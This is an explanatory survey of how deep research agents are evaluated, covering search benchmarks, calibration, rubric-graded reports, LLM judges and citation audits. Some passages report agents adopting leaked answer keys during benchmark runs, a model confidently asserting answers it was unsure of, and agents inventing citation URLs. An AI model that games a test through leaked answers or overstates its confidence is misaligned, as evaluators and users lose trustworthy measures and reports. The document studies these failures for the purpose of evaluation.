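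The comparison with supplied documents somewhat exaggerates the problem, because it gave the model whole documents as well as removing the distractors. The search tool showed only the first 512 tokens of each result. When the researchers let GPT-4.1 open full documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%, so short previews caused some of its failures.

A bigger concern is the size of the collection. In *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that 100,000 hand-picked documents leave out the main difficulty of real search, which is ranking the right page above millions of plausible wrong ones. They built a test from 232 BrowseComp questions and an index of 25.6 million documents from English Wikipedia. In their system, a language model predicts words that the right page is likely to contain, checks how common each word is in the index, and puts the useful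 ones into a single BM25 query instead of searching repeatedly.

That one query found 36.1% of the relevant documents in its top 100 results, more than agents from the search company Perplexity that could browse for up to 100 turns. Yang and colleagues conclude that the wording of queries is what limits agents, which fits the finding that weaker models can read the right pages but fail to find them. But 36.1% is still fairly low, and the test counted documents found rather than questions answered.

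### Whether agents know when they are wrong

An agent with 91% accuracy is much more useful if it can point out which answers belong to the other 9%. BrowseComp's instructions therefore require a confidence, as a percentage, with every answer. Graders sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,(\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b)^2}$$

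Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $n$ is the total number of answers, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. A perfectly calibrated agent has an error of zero. An agent that reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 35% of the time has an error of 55 percentage points.

GPT-4.1 came close to that example. With the semantic retriever, it was right 35.4% of the time and had a calibration error of 54.7 points, compared with 44.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 9.1 for GPT-5. Chen and colleagues' results also show that calibration doesn't automatically improve with accuracy. With the better retriever, o3's accuracy rose by 14 points, but its calibration error also rose, from 12.6 to 16.8 points. Longer reasoning improved calibration in gpt-oss-20B but made little difference in the larger gpt-oss-120B.

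Those models are from 2025, and newer ones still have the problem. In other tests, Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. It made slightly more false factual claims than Opus 4.8, despite being more accurate overall. This can happen when a model declines fewer questions, because it can then give both more right answers and more wrong ones.

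BrowseComp is usually scored on accuracy alone, which gives agents no reason to decline to answer. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, and no answer earns zero, so even a wild guess is worth making. A confident error and an admission that the search failed both score zero, but the error may be far worse for someone who will act on the answer.

### Complete lists

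The answer to many factual questions is a list, such as every country that taxed carbon in a given year or every company that sells a certain part. DeepSearchQA, a benchmark of 900 prompts in 17 fields, tests this kind of search against an answer key.

The usual score is F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of the agent's items that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of the correct items that the agent found:

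$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If the answer key has ten countries and the agent lists nine of them with no mistakes, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.9 and its F1 is about 0.95. Adding dozens of doubtful countries would raise its recall but lower its precision.

It is harder for an agent to tell when a list is complete than when a single answer is correct. An agent that finds the bridge engineer can check the name against the four clues and stop. When it has to list countries, it may easily confirm each one, but it can't tell from the clues that there is an eleventh. It has to judge from its own failed searches whether it has looked in enough places.

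Even so, Opus 4.6 reached an average F1 of 91.3% in Anthropic's tests, and 92.5% when a lead agent delegated the work to sub-agents. Agents are therefore good at this too, but the average doesn't show how their errors are spread across lists. An agent could score about 95% by omitting one item from every ten-item list, or by getting most lists exactly right and a few badly wrong. A pharmacist who needs every drug that interacts with a certain medicine could find the second kind of agent more useful, provided that it flagged the lists it was unsure of.

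### Agents that find the answer key

An agent's search results can include online discussions of the benchmark it is being tested on. If the agent reads the answer there, it gets credit for research it didn't do. This is called search-time contamination, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three grades of it in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*.

The mildest form of leakage is benchmark metadata leakage, in which the search results include links to places such as dataset repositories or exam-preparation sites, though the agent may never open them. Question-context leakage occurs when the agent reads a page that contains the question's wording or the passage it is based on, but not the answer. In explicit answer leakage, the page contains both the question and the correct answer.

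Each grade needs its own detection method. To catch suspicious links, the researchers matched web addresses against a list of patterns. For leaked questions, they found the longest run of text that a page shared with the question and divided its length by the question's length. A language model then judged whether the page gave away the answer. On one benchmark with hand-labelled cases, the model found 83.3% of the leaked answers with no false alarms.

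The team applied these methods to six sets of medical questions, mainly with the open agent Tongyi DeepResearch. The agent came across explicit answers for about a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set from Indian medical entrance exams, but for fewer than 1% in the newer MedXpertQA. It usually adopted the explicit answers it found. On the MedQA set, its provisional answers were right 8% of the time just before an explicit leak and 90% just after. Milder grades of leakage did not consistently improve accuracy, and some groups of questions with only metadata leakage had lower accuracy than the clean ones.

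Wang and colleagues estimate that leakage inflated the agent's accuracy by up to 4 percentage points on 149 biology, chemistry and medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure appears to be the difference between its accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) and on the 77 that showed no sign of leakage (20.8%), but those 77 may have been harder than the rest. The agent saw explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions. If it would otherwise have got all three wrong, those leaks added 2 points. On MedQA and MedMCQA, accuracy was higher on the questions with no sign of leakage than on the whole set.

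Agents can also see leaked answers often without scoring much higher. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It got 99% right with web search and 97% without it, so the leaks can't have added more than about 2 points. Leaks also occur outside the open web. Valyu, an agent that seems to search restricted sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on MedQA but a 78% leakage rate on a benchmark made from PubMed articles.

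Medical exam questions are unusually exposed to leaks because so many study sites copy them. BrowseComp has had smaller leaks too. In March 2026 Anthropic corrected its scores for Opus 4.6 after an improved check found answers that the model hadn't obtained in the intended way. In the run with several agents, the check flagged 11 of the 1,266 questions. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those questions again. The agents still got eight right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

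For the best single-agent run, the new check flagged three cases the old one had missed. Anthropic marked these wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Each of the two corrections amounts to three questions, far too few to explain the rise in BrowseComp scores. Rerunning flagged questions is still worthwhile, because counting all 11 as wrong would have lowered the team of agents' score by 0.87 points instead of 0.24.

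These checks give only a lower limit on the problem, since they miss leaks that leave no trace in the record of a run. An agent may also have learned an answer in training, and its transcript could then look like a lucky first guess. Opus 5's training data extends to May 2026, more than a year after OpenAI published BrowseComp. A fixed document collection like the one in BrowseComp-Plus can keep answer keys out of the search results, but it can't remove them from a model's memory. New or private questions avoid this problem, at least until somebody posts them online.

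### What an answer key can't measure

A correct answer doesn't show that the agent had good grounds for it. The agent may have confirmed only two of four clues and guessed, or cited pages that don't support its answer. In Chen and colleagues' tests with the semantic retriever, only 59% of the documents Claude Opus 4 cited were among those human checkers had accepted as evidence, compared with 92% for o3. Scoring only the final answer doesn't measure this difference or show where a failed search went wrong.

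Writing questions this way also leaves out much of what makes research difficult. Someone who works backwards from a fact can write only questions with a known, short answer, and has good reason to choose facts that sources agree on. The agent can therefore assume that an answer exists and fits the clues, which it can't do when an engineer asks why silicon battery cells lose capacity. That question also requires weighing conflicting studies, and no answer key could list one right way to do that.

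## Reports graded against criteria: how well agents synthesise

Two good reports on why silicon battery cells lose capacity might not share a single sentence, so graders can't use exact match as they do for search answers. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) points out that what counts as success depends on the benchmark. Graders compare a report with another report, check it against a rubric, or do both. An LLM judge does most of the reading, because people would take too long to grade hundreds of reports that each run to thousands of words.

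### Scoring against a reference report

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) started from 96,147 questions that people had put to a chatbot with web search. A language model picked out the 44,019 that required real research and sorted them into 22 fields. Specialists then proposed tasks in roughly the same proportions across those fields, and the team kept 100, half in Chinese and half in English.

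The team's measure of quality is RACE (Reference-based and Adaptive Criteria-driven Evaluation). For each task, an LLM judge decides how much weight to give comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability, and writes detailed criteria under each heading. It then scores both the agent's report and a reference report on every criterion. If $S_{\text{agent}}$ and $S_{\text{ref}}$ are the two weighted totals, the result on a 100-point scale is

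$$\text{RACE} = 100 \times \frac{S_{\text{agent}}}{S_{\text{agent}} + S_{\text{ref}}}$$

A report that the judge rates equal to the reference gets a RACE score of 50, whether both are excellent or both are poor. If the judge gives the reference 8 points out of 10, a report that also gets 8 scores 50 (8/16), one that gets 6 scores 43 (6/14), and one that gets a perfect 10 scores only 56 (10/18). A RACE score of 55 can therefore be close to the highest possible, and a gap of two or three points can be large.

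Gemini's deep research agent, not a human expert, wrote the reference reports in April 2025, so a score of 50 means parity with that agent at that time. Du and colleagues included references because judges that read one report at a time tended to give every report high marks.

A separate method, FACT (Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness), grades citations. A model extracts each statement with the web address the report cites for it, and removes duplicates. The software fetches the page, and a judge decides whether the page supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of statements that are supported, and effective citations is the average number of supported statements per report.

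The two measures can favour different agents. In 2025, Gemini's agent averaged 111 effective citations per report with 81% accuracy, while Perplexity's averaged 31 with 90% accuracy. Gemini's reports therefore contained roughly 25 unsupported statements each, compared with three or four in Perplexity's. FACT passes a statement that the cited page supports, even if the page is wrong. Other researchers audit citations independently of these grades.

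### Scoring against experts' criteria

In RACE, one language model writes the criteria and another wrote the reference, so the benchmark could reward whatever language models already tend to produce. For *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people write all 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria, with 20 to 43 criteria per prompt. One person drafted each prompt and its rubric, then revised them with a second person, and a third reviewed the result independently. The work took more than 2,800 hours. These "experts" had strong technical backgrounds and knew the areas they chose, but weren't necessarily specialists in them.

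Some criteria check what the prompt explicitly asks for. Others check implicit requirements, which a knowledgeable reader would expect without asking, such as the side effects in a report on a medical treatment. There are also criteria for synthesis, references, clarity and following instructions. Each has a weight from −5 to +5, and negative weights penalise particular mistakes. The score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

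where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $m_i$ is 1 if the report meets it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The denominator includes only the positive weights, so it is the highest score a report could get.

Here is a small invented rubric for the question about silicon cells:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how cracks in the protective film use up lithium | +5 | Met | 5 |
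| Explains how silicon particles lose electrical contact | +4 | Partly met | 2 |
| Judges which process matters more, and under what conditions | +4 | Not met | 0 |
| Gives a measured rate of capacity loss, with its source | +2 | Met | 2 |
| Compares cells tested at different temperatures as if only the material differed | −3 | Met | −3 |

The positive weights add up to 15 and the report earns 6 points, so it scores 6/15, or 40%. It loses 27 percentage points for not judging between the two processes and another 20 for the misleading comparison. Some benchmarks don't give partial credit, so "partly met" would count as "not met" and the same report would score 4/15, or 27%.

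Benchmark developers can also extract criteria from something an expert has already written. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops AI, uses one such benchmark, DeepResearch Bench II, in its *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026). The benchmark has 132 tasks and 9,430 criteria, or about 71 per task. Software extracted the criteria from investigative articles written by experts, people revised them, and experts spent more than 400 hours on review. The criteria cover information recall, analysis and presentation. To pass a criterion, a report must contain the particular fact or inference, with any numbers matching.

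### Results from autumn 2026

Meituan tested its own agent, LongCat-DeepResearch, against the deep research products of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, running Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. These are some of the scores:

| Measure | Gemini | ChatGPT | Claude | LongCat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench: RACE | 50.2 | 55.0 | 53.4 | 55.3 |
| DeepResearch Bench II: information recall | 41.8 | 42.0 | 44.4 | 46.4 |
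| DeepResearch Bench II: analysis | 51.3 | 52.3 | 51.2 | 60.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench II: presentation | 84.8 | 87.0 | 81.0 | 83.1 |
| ResearchRubrics: explicit requirements | 76.4 | 83.6 | 79.6 | 87.0 |
| ResearchRubrics: implicit requirements | 60.3 | 70.4 | 70.6 | 79.5 |
| ResearchRubrics: citation quality | 32.7 | 64.4 | 67.3 | 65.0 |
| ResearchRubrics: overall | 64.9 | 74.2 | 72.9 | 79.8 |

Agents do best on presentation in DeepResearch Bench II and worst on information recall. Every agent included fewer than half of the facts that the criteria required, and scored 7 to 14 points higher on analysis. Agents find more than 90% of the obscure facts in BrowseComp, but a BrowseComp question specifies what to find, whereas the writer of a report has to decide which facts to include. The recall criteria also reflect what one author chose to include, so a report could fail many of them while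 supporting the same conclusion with different but equally good facts.

*RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of expert matters. The team collected 3,079 Chinese financial reports, grouped them into 99 types and identified the analytical questions that recur within each type. For oil and gas producers, one question is what gives a firm an advantage over its peers and whether the advantage can last. A typical expert report covered only 54% of the questions for its type. When the team graded agents only on the questions raised by the report behind each task, the agents' scores rose by 10.5 points on average and their ranking changed.

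The best of ten agents, running Claude Opus 5.5, scored 59.5 out of 100 on the full set of questions. That isn't directly comparable with the experts' 54%, because an agent also earns partial credit within each question. Still, if a typical expert report covers only about half of the questions, the agent's score doesn't show that it is worse than a financial analyst.

Wang and colleagues also found that the agents scored 59 to 67 on questions that most expert reports of the type address, but only 42 to 54 on less commonly addressed questions that the team selected for their analytical depth. Agents seem to be better at standard analysis than at the kind that makes a report stand out, and an overall score for analysis would not show this difference.

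Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, measured coverage on a much larger scale, without expert reports. Their software starts from a Wikipedia article, follows links up to three steps away, and turns each retained link into a criterion that asks whether the report covers the relationship between the two topics. The benchmark has 144 tasks and 44,102 criteria, or about 300 per task. Agents see only a general research question. Breadth $B$ measures how many of the main directions a report covers, depth $D$ measures how far it follows chains of related topics, and the overall score for a task is

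$$S = \sqrt{B \times D}$$

A report with a breadth of 0.9 and a depth of 0.1 therefore scores 0.3, although its plain average is 0.5. Claude Opus 5 scored highest of 16 agents, at 57.0%, ahead of Grok 4.5 at 51.0%. Claude Opus 5's depth (61.9%) was higher than its breadth (53.1%), but this doesn't prove that agents are better at depth, because the depth formula gives extra weight to the chains a report covers best.

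Tools affect the scores here too. Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.5% with its built-in web search and 47.9% in the researchers' harness. That harness searched only a copy of Wikipedia, the source of all the criteria, so the agent may have improved mainly because its search was limited to the right source. Claude Opus 4.8 selected the topics and wrote the questions and criteria, which might favour a related model. When Kimi K2.6, from a different developer, built the tasks, Opus 5 still came first of four agents on ten sample tasks, but its lead over Grok 4.5 fell from 5.6 to 2.6 points.

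*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 40 tasks from the other benchmarks. A judge rated each report separately for responsiveness, or how fully it does what the task asks, and the agents scored from 70 to 94. For reasoning and synthesis, the judge compared each report with the other agents' reports. Scores ran from 16 to 83 for reasoning and from 14 to 79 for synthesis. These comparative scores can't show whether agents are generally weak in either category, because one agent's gain is another's loss and the nine scores average 50 however good the reports are.

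These scores are still useful for comparing agents. LongCat-DeepResearch scored 82.6 for reasoning, against 74.8 for ChatGPT's agent running GPT-6. ChatGPT's agent did better on evidence and readability and came first overall, with 83.1 to LongCat's 82.6. Some CompareDR researchers work at Meituan, which makes LongCat, although they ranked a competitor first.

How an agent organises its work can matter as much as the model it runs on. An earlier LongCat model scored 33.1 on DeepResearch Bench II when it researched in a single loop and wrote the report directly. In Meituan's new harness, several planners agree on what the report needs, separate agents research and write each section, and editors remove repetition. The same model scored 48.7 in this harness, and switching to the newer model raised the score only to 51.4. The single loop and the harness didn't use equal computation, so some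 of the harness's gain may come from doing more research.

Progress since 2025 has been uneven. On ResearchRubrics, without partial credit, Gemini's agent rose from 61.5% in Sharma and colleagues' tests to 64.9% in Meituan's, and OpenAI's from 59.7% to 74.2%. These scores are hardly comparable with the 91% on BrowseComp, so they don't show that agents are worse at reports than at search. A report gets 100% only if it has every item on a long list of desirable features. A competent analyst's score would be a better point of comparison, but none of these sets of results includes one.

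### How far to trust the graders

Experts often disagree about which of two reports is better. In Du and colleagues' study, they agreed on 68.4% of pairs. RACE agreed with the experts on 71.3%, and a judge with a simple scoring prompt on 58.9%. When the team compared average scores for whole agents, RACE had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the experts, but there were only four agents, and the simple prompt did almost as well.

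Judges are more dependable when they check specific criteria. Sharma and colleagues measured judges' agreement with human graders using macro-F1, the F1 score calculated separately for each verdict and then averaged. It was 0.72–0.76 when a criterion could only be met or not met, but 0.53–0.57 when partial credit was allowed. Huang and colleagues got 0.89 for their narrower yes-or-no criteria. Adding short examples to the ResearchRubrics criteria improved agreement slightly, while letting a model expand the criteria lowered it by about 20 points.

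Agreement on single criteria doesn't guarantee good judgements of whole reports. Wu and colleagues asked people to compare 80 pairs of reports. The benchmarks' own scoring methods matched the human preference for 64% of pairs. A judge that read both reports and chose one matched 84%. CompareDR's more elaborate mix of criteria and comparisons matched 86%, but the two-point difference could be due to chance.

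The team also edited 40 reports to make them better, and people confirmed the improvements. RACE detected only 12 of the 40 improvements, while CompareDR's method detected 32. Of 40 edits that made reports worse, the two methods detected 20 and 19. A small rise in a RACE score is therefore weak evidence that a particular report has improved.

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested how judges choose between reports when they have no rubric. The correct choice was the report that scored higher on the original benchmark, after people had checked the ranking. In 63.5% of the 52 mistakes examined from three models, the judge had relied on qualities that the rubric didn't reward.

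One question was whether small language models gain more from reinforcement learning or from distillation, which means training them on a larger model's output. The rubric gave the most weight to explaining why distillation works better. One report earned 10 of the 18 available points and the other earned 6, but all three judges preferred the lower-scoring report for its newer sources and concrete experimental results. That preference is defensible. Some of these mistakes seem to be disagreements about what makes a report useful, and a rubric treats one view of that as correct.

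Other mistakes are harder to excuse. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred a report with no references for its specific details, such as a "60.82% power reduction", while acknowledging that the citations might not be real. DeepSeek-V3 chose a report with diagrams, code and headings over a short one that cited the official specification. Judges mistook length or structure for substance in only four cases, or 7.7% of the errors. However, Liu and colleagues chose reports of similar length for most comparisons, so this bias may be more common elsewhere.

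In ResearchRubrics, longer reports from Gemini's and OpenAI's agents tended to score higher, with a correlation of about 0.24 to 0.28. This isn't necessarily bias, because a longer report can meet more criteria by including more useful material. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of length directly by adding irrelevant or repeated text to 30 reports. The irrelevant text made reports 40% longer. Scores didn't detectably rise in either case, although the test was too small to rule out gains of up to about 3 points. They didn't test on-topic padding, which an agent would be more likely to write. Any bias towards longer reports would have wider effects where developers also use rubrics as training rewards, as in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026).

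The choice of judge also affects the scores. When Wang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with GPT-6-luna, scores fell by 8 points on average, but the ranking of agents stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 means an identical order). Agents swapped places only if the first judge had scored them within 2 points of each other. In CompareDR, though, the rankings from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of only 0.4 on a sample of 20 tasks. Swapping the order of the two reports also reversed Gemini 2.5 Pro's choice of the better one in 15% of comparisons, and GPT-5.5's in 6%. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate judge of individual criteria in both ResearchRubrics and DRBench Pro, so a model that judges well with one method may judge poorly with another.

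Using rubrics is reasonable despite these problems. They make the standard explicit, so a developer can see which requirement a report failed and dispute either the verdict or the requirement. They also detect omissions. When Wang and colleagues deleted the passages that answered one analytical question, the average score for that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21, while scores for unrelated questions barely changed. In DRBench Pro, three experts rated 72 reports without using the rubric, and their overall ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with the benchmark's scores. Comparing reports with each other may match people's preferences better, but it can't show whether all the agents have improved together.

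The most serious limitation is that a report can contain every required analysis and still reason badly. In RubricAtlas, the two judges agreed fairly well on whether required content was present, with a kappa of 0.71 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When they looked for ten kinds of flaw in the arguments, the median kappa was only 0.16. For one kind, flaws in how reports handled their sources' qualifications, one judge flagged 341 questions and the other 25, with only 8 in common. Grades for a finished report, like grades for search answers, also reveal little about the work behind it, a limitation that *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) raises. Current rubric scores are therefore much better evidence that agents include the right material than that they draw sound conclusions from it.

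## Audits of citations and of agents' working records

A report can meet every criterion in a rubric and still cite pages that don't support its claims. Du and colleagues check citations with their FACT score, which is one part of a benchmark. Other researchers have focused on checking citations, and some have examined the full records of agents' runs to find where the errors began.

### Opening the cited pages

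Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models a web search tool and research questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. Software split each report into sentences, matched the sentences to their links and downloaded the pages. It first checked whether each link opened. An LLM judge then decided whether the page was on the sentence's topic, and whether it supported the sentence's facts. These are some of the results:

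| Model | Link opens | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

All 11 proprietary models scored above 94% for working links and above 80% for relevance, but only 39% to 77% for factual support. A reader who clicked on a few links would therefore see little sign of the problem. Newer models weren't always better, since Opus 4.6 scored 23 points lower on support than Opus 4.5.

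Some features of the design probably lowered the support scores. The fact-checking judge gave zero if the page contradicted the facts, if the page didn't contain them, or if the judge was uncertain. The software also applied a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, some of which the agent may have taken from elsewhere. The relevance judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of a page, or about 800 words. Onweller and colleagues give no limit for the fact-checking judge, but if it saw the same extract, a correct citation to page 12 of a PDF would fail.

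The samples also seem small. The question set had 130 queries, but the share for which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one-thirtieth, which suggests that each model was tested on about 30 queries.

### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models. The share of sentences with factual support fell in both:

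| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall from 2 tool calls to 150 was 42 percentage points, while working links and relevance stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues attribute this to information overload, in which a model with many sources mixes up which fact came from where. That is plausible, but an agent that has made 150 calls, unlike one that has read only a page or two, can also combine several sources in one sentence, and then no single page supports the whole sentence. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Some of the percentages may come from very few sentences (78.6% would fit 11 out of 14), so the general decline is more trustworthy than any single figure.

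On BrowseComp, by contrast, more searching usually improves accuracy. An agent looking for one answer can discard every page except the one that contains it, whereas an agent writing a report has to keep track of the source of each fact it uses.

### References that don't exist

Some links fail because the agent made them up. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten systems cited in answers to DeepResearch Bench. When an address didn't open, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, they counted the page as having gone offline; otherwise, they counted the address as invented.

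Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses didn't open, and 3% to 13% seemed to be invented. The two deep research agents together invented 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary web search. But Gemini's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' addresses and had the highest rate of invention, at 13.3%. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary models, so the combined figure is weak evidence that deep research itself makes invention more common. Rao and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds, but gaps in the archive raise the figures, because a real page that it never saved counts as invented.

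Dead links are fairly easy to fix. With a tool for checking addresses, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cut the share of links that didn't open from 5–16% to less than 1%. But models have to act on the results, and the smaller GPT-5-nano called the tool and then kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged.

Audits can also create the errors they report. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) withdrew an earlier finding that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led to no identifiable publication. The original software had read the references from PDFs, where spaces between words often disappear. It joined identifiers to the text that followed them, found no match in any database, and labelled the references phantoms. It also mistook fragments of tables for references, and extracted no references at all from 16 of the papers.

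For the second audit, İlter read the reference lists from the papers' source files, separated "not found" from "not checked", and reviewed the doubtful cases by hand. Of 9,012 references, 13 (0.14%) were fabricated. None of the 13 was among the 939 citations that the first audit had flagged.

The 0.14% figure comes from published survey papers, so it isn't an estimate for agents' reports. Nine of the 13 fabricated references recombined parts of real publications, such as a real system's name with invented authors. Two of those nine had the correct identifier of the paper they distorted, so a link checker would have accepted them.

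### Why error rates differ between audits

Much of the variation comes from what auditors count as an error. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) describes an audit of biomedical answers from three open models. The answers contained 4,649 citations to papers or trials that exist. The cited source fully supported the claim in 37% of these citations, partly supported it in 47%, and was the wrong source in 16%. The error rate is therefore 16% if partial support is acceptable and 63% if it is not. With a different model as the judge, the share of wrong sources fell to 11%.

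Automatic judges can be too strict or too lenient about partial support. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), an automatic scorer at first labelled 40 of 100 claims as partly supported, while two human annotators used that label for 10 and 3. The judge in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) was too lenient. It agreed with researchers on 69% of 80 claims, and in 85% of the disagreements it accepted a claim that the researcher had rejected, so its support rate was about 22 points higher than theirs.

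Audits also differ in how they treat missing or scattered evidence. Wu and colleagues use a separate verdict for insufficient material, so a page that fails to load doesn't count against a claim. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) points out that checking citations one at a time, as FACT does, underestimates support for claims that rest on several sources together.

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, tested six deep research systems on 100 tasks chosen because agents tend to hallucinate on them. If the cited documents didn't support a claim, the team searched everything else the agent had retrieved. The cited documents didn't support 22% to 32% of claims, a lower error rate than most models had in Onweller and colleagues' audit, despite the harder tasks. The team found no support for 10% to 15% of claims in anything the agent had retrieved, while for another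 7% to 21% the agent had found the evidence but cited something else.

Human checkers make mistakes too. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check reports in their own fields, and hid some claims with known answers among the rest. Four-fifths of these hidden claims contained planted errors. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds of reviewing evidence gathered by AI agents, so human labels are more trustworthy when the checker doesn't have to do all the searching.

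### The arithmetic of long reports

Suppose a report contains $n$ claims, and each has the same probability $p$ of being supported, independently of the others. Then

$$\text{expected number unsupported} = n(1-p), \qquad P(\text{all supported}) = p^n$$

Huang and colleagues had their specialists check 40 claims per report. With $n = 40$, the results are:

| Support per claim | Expected number unsupported | Chance that every claim is supported |
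|---|---|---|
| 77% | 9.2 | about 1 in 35,000 |
| 98% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 99.9% | 0.04 | 96% |

The first row uses the best score in Onweller and colleagues' audit. Even at 98%, most reports with 40 claims would contain at least one unsupported claim. For a 95% chance that all 40 are supported, each claim would need about a 99.87% chance of being supported.

The best agents answer about 91% of BrowseComp questions correctly. If they were right about 91% of the claims in a report, only 2% of 40-claim reports would be free of errors. Reports can therefore seem much less reliable than search answers even when the agent handles each fact equally well. Whether agents have reached the second stage, integrated reporting, depends on whether a "reliable" report must have no errors or just few enough for a person to correct. Agents are far from the first standard, but nine doubtful citations may be tolerable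 in a draft that an analyst will check anyway.

Real errors aren't independent. For example, 11 of İlter's 13 fabricated references were in two papers. If half of an agent's reports had support for every claim and the other half had support for 54% of claims, the average would still be 77% and the expected number of unsupported claims would still be 9.2. But about half the reports, instead of almost none, would be free of unsupported claims. An unsupported claim may also be true, so these figures don't measure how many false statements a reader will believe.

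Finding the errors takes time. If 77% of a report's claims are supported, someone who checks five at random has about a 27% chance of finding nothing wrong. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that tracing claims to their evidence is now a bigger bottleneck than writing reports. It proposes measuring how many claims have a traceable source, whether those sources support them, whether the report discloses conflicting evidence, and how much effort a check takes. Measuring effort seems especially useful, because two reports with the same error rate can take very different amounts of work to correct.

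### Errors in search and in report writing

To see how errors arise, researchers have to read the agent's trajectory as well as its report. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* analyzes deep search and deep research separately and uses GPT-5 to judge each run. On BrowseComp, poor search queries were the most common problem, affecting 47 of 100 runs with the open model MiroThinker-30B and 41 with GPT-5-mini. But the pattern depended on the model and the test. On another search benchmark, XBench-DS, GPT-5-mini stopped too early in 75 of 100 runs, compared with one for MiroThinker.

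For report writing, the same analysis covers 100 runs from each of two systems. A run could have more than one error:

| Error | Open Deep Research, with GPT-5 | Step Deep Research, with Step-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Drifted from the user's request | 51 | 7 |
| Made claims that the evidence didn't support | 25 | 80 |
| Ignored conflicts or relied too much on one source | 10 | 23 |
| No error | 44 | 13 |

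The two systems used different models and harnesses, so it's impossible to tell which was responsible for the contrast. Still, the contrast suggests that no single fix will work for every agent.

Technical errors, such as using the wrong tool or opening a blocked page, mattered less. MiroThinker made them in 72% of its steps on GAIA, a test of general assistants, but answered 63% of the questions correctly. On BrowseComp it made them in 25% of its steps and answered 17% correctly. Agents can often recover from a failed tool call by trying again, but a bad search strategy is harder to correct. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) attributes about 78% of failed BrowseComp runs to the choice of search direction.

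These labels may be unreliable. In six of the eight search comparisons, the share of runs the judge labeled error-free was within three percentage points of the share with correct answers. The judge may have been good at finding the errors that affected answers, or it may have looked for errors mainly when the answer was wrong.

In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had human experts check error labels proposed by language models for 2,790 runs on short-answer questions. They counted a failed search or a tentative guess as an error only if the agent later relied on it. Even so, 67.7% of all runs and 36.9% of successful runs contained an error.

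Gaps in the evidence were the most common fault, but runs with some rarer faults, such as a skipped check or a poor choice of candidates, were more likely to fail. Wang and colleagues also found that agents searched often and made fairly few errors per search, but erred much more often when choosing between candidates or writing the final answer.

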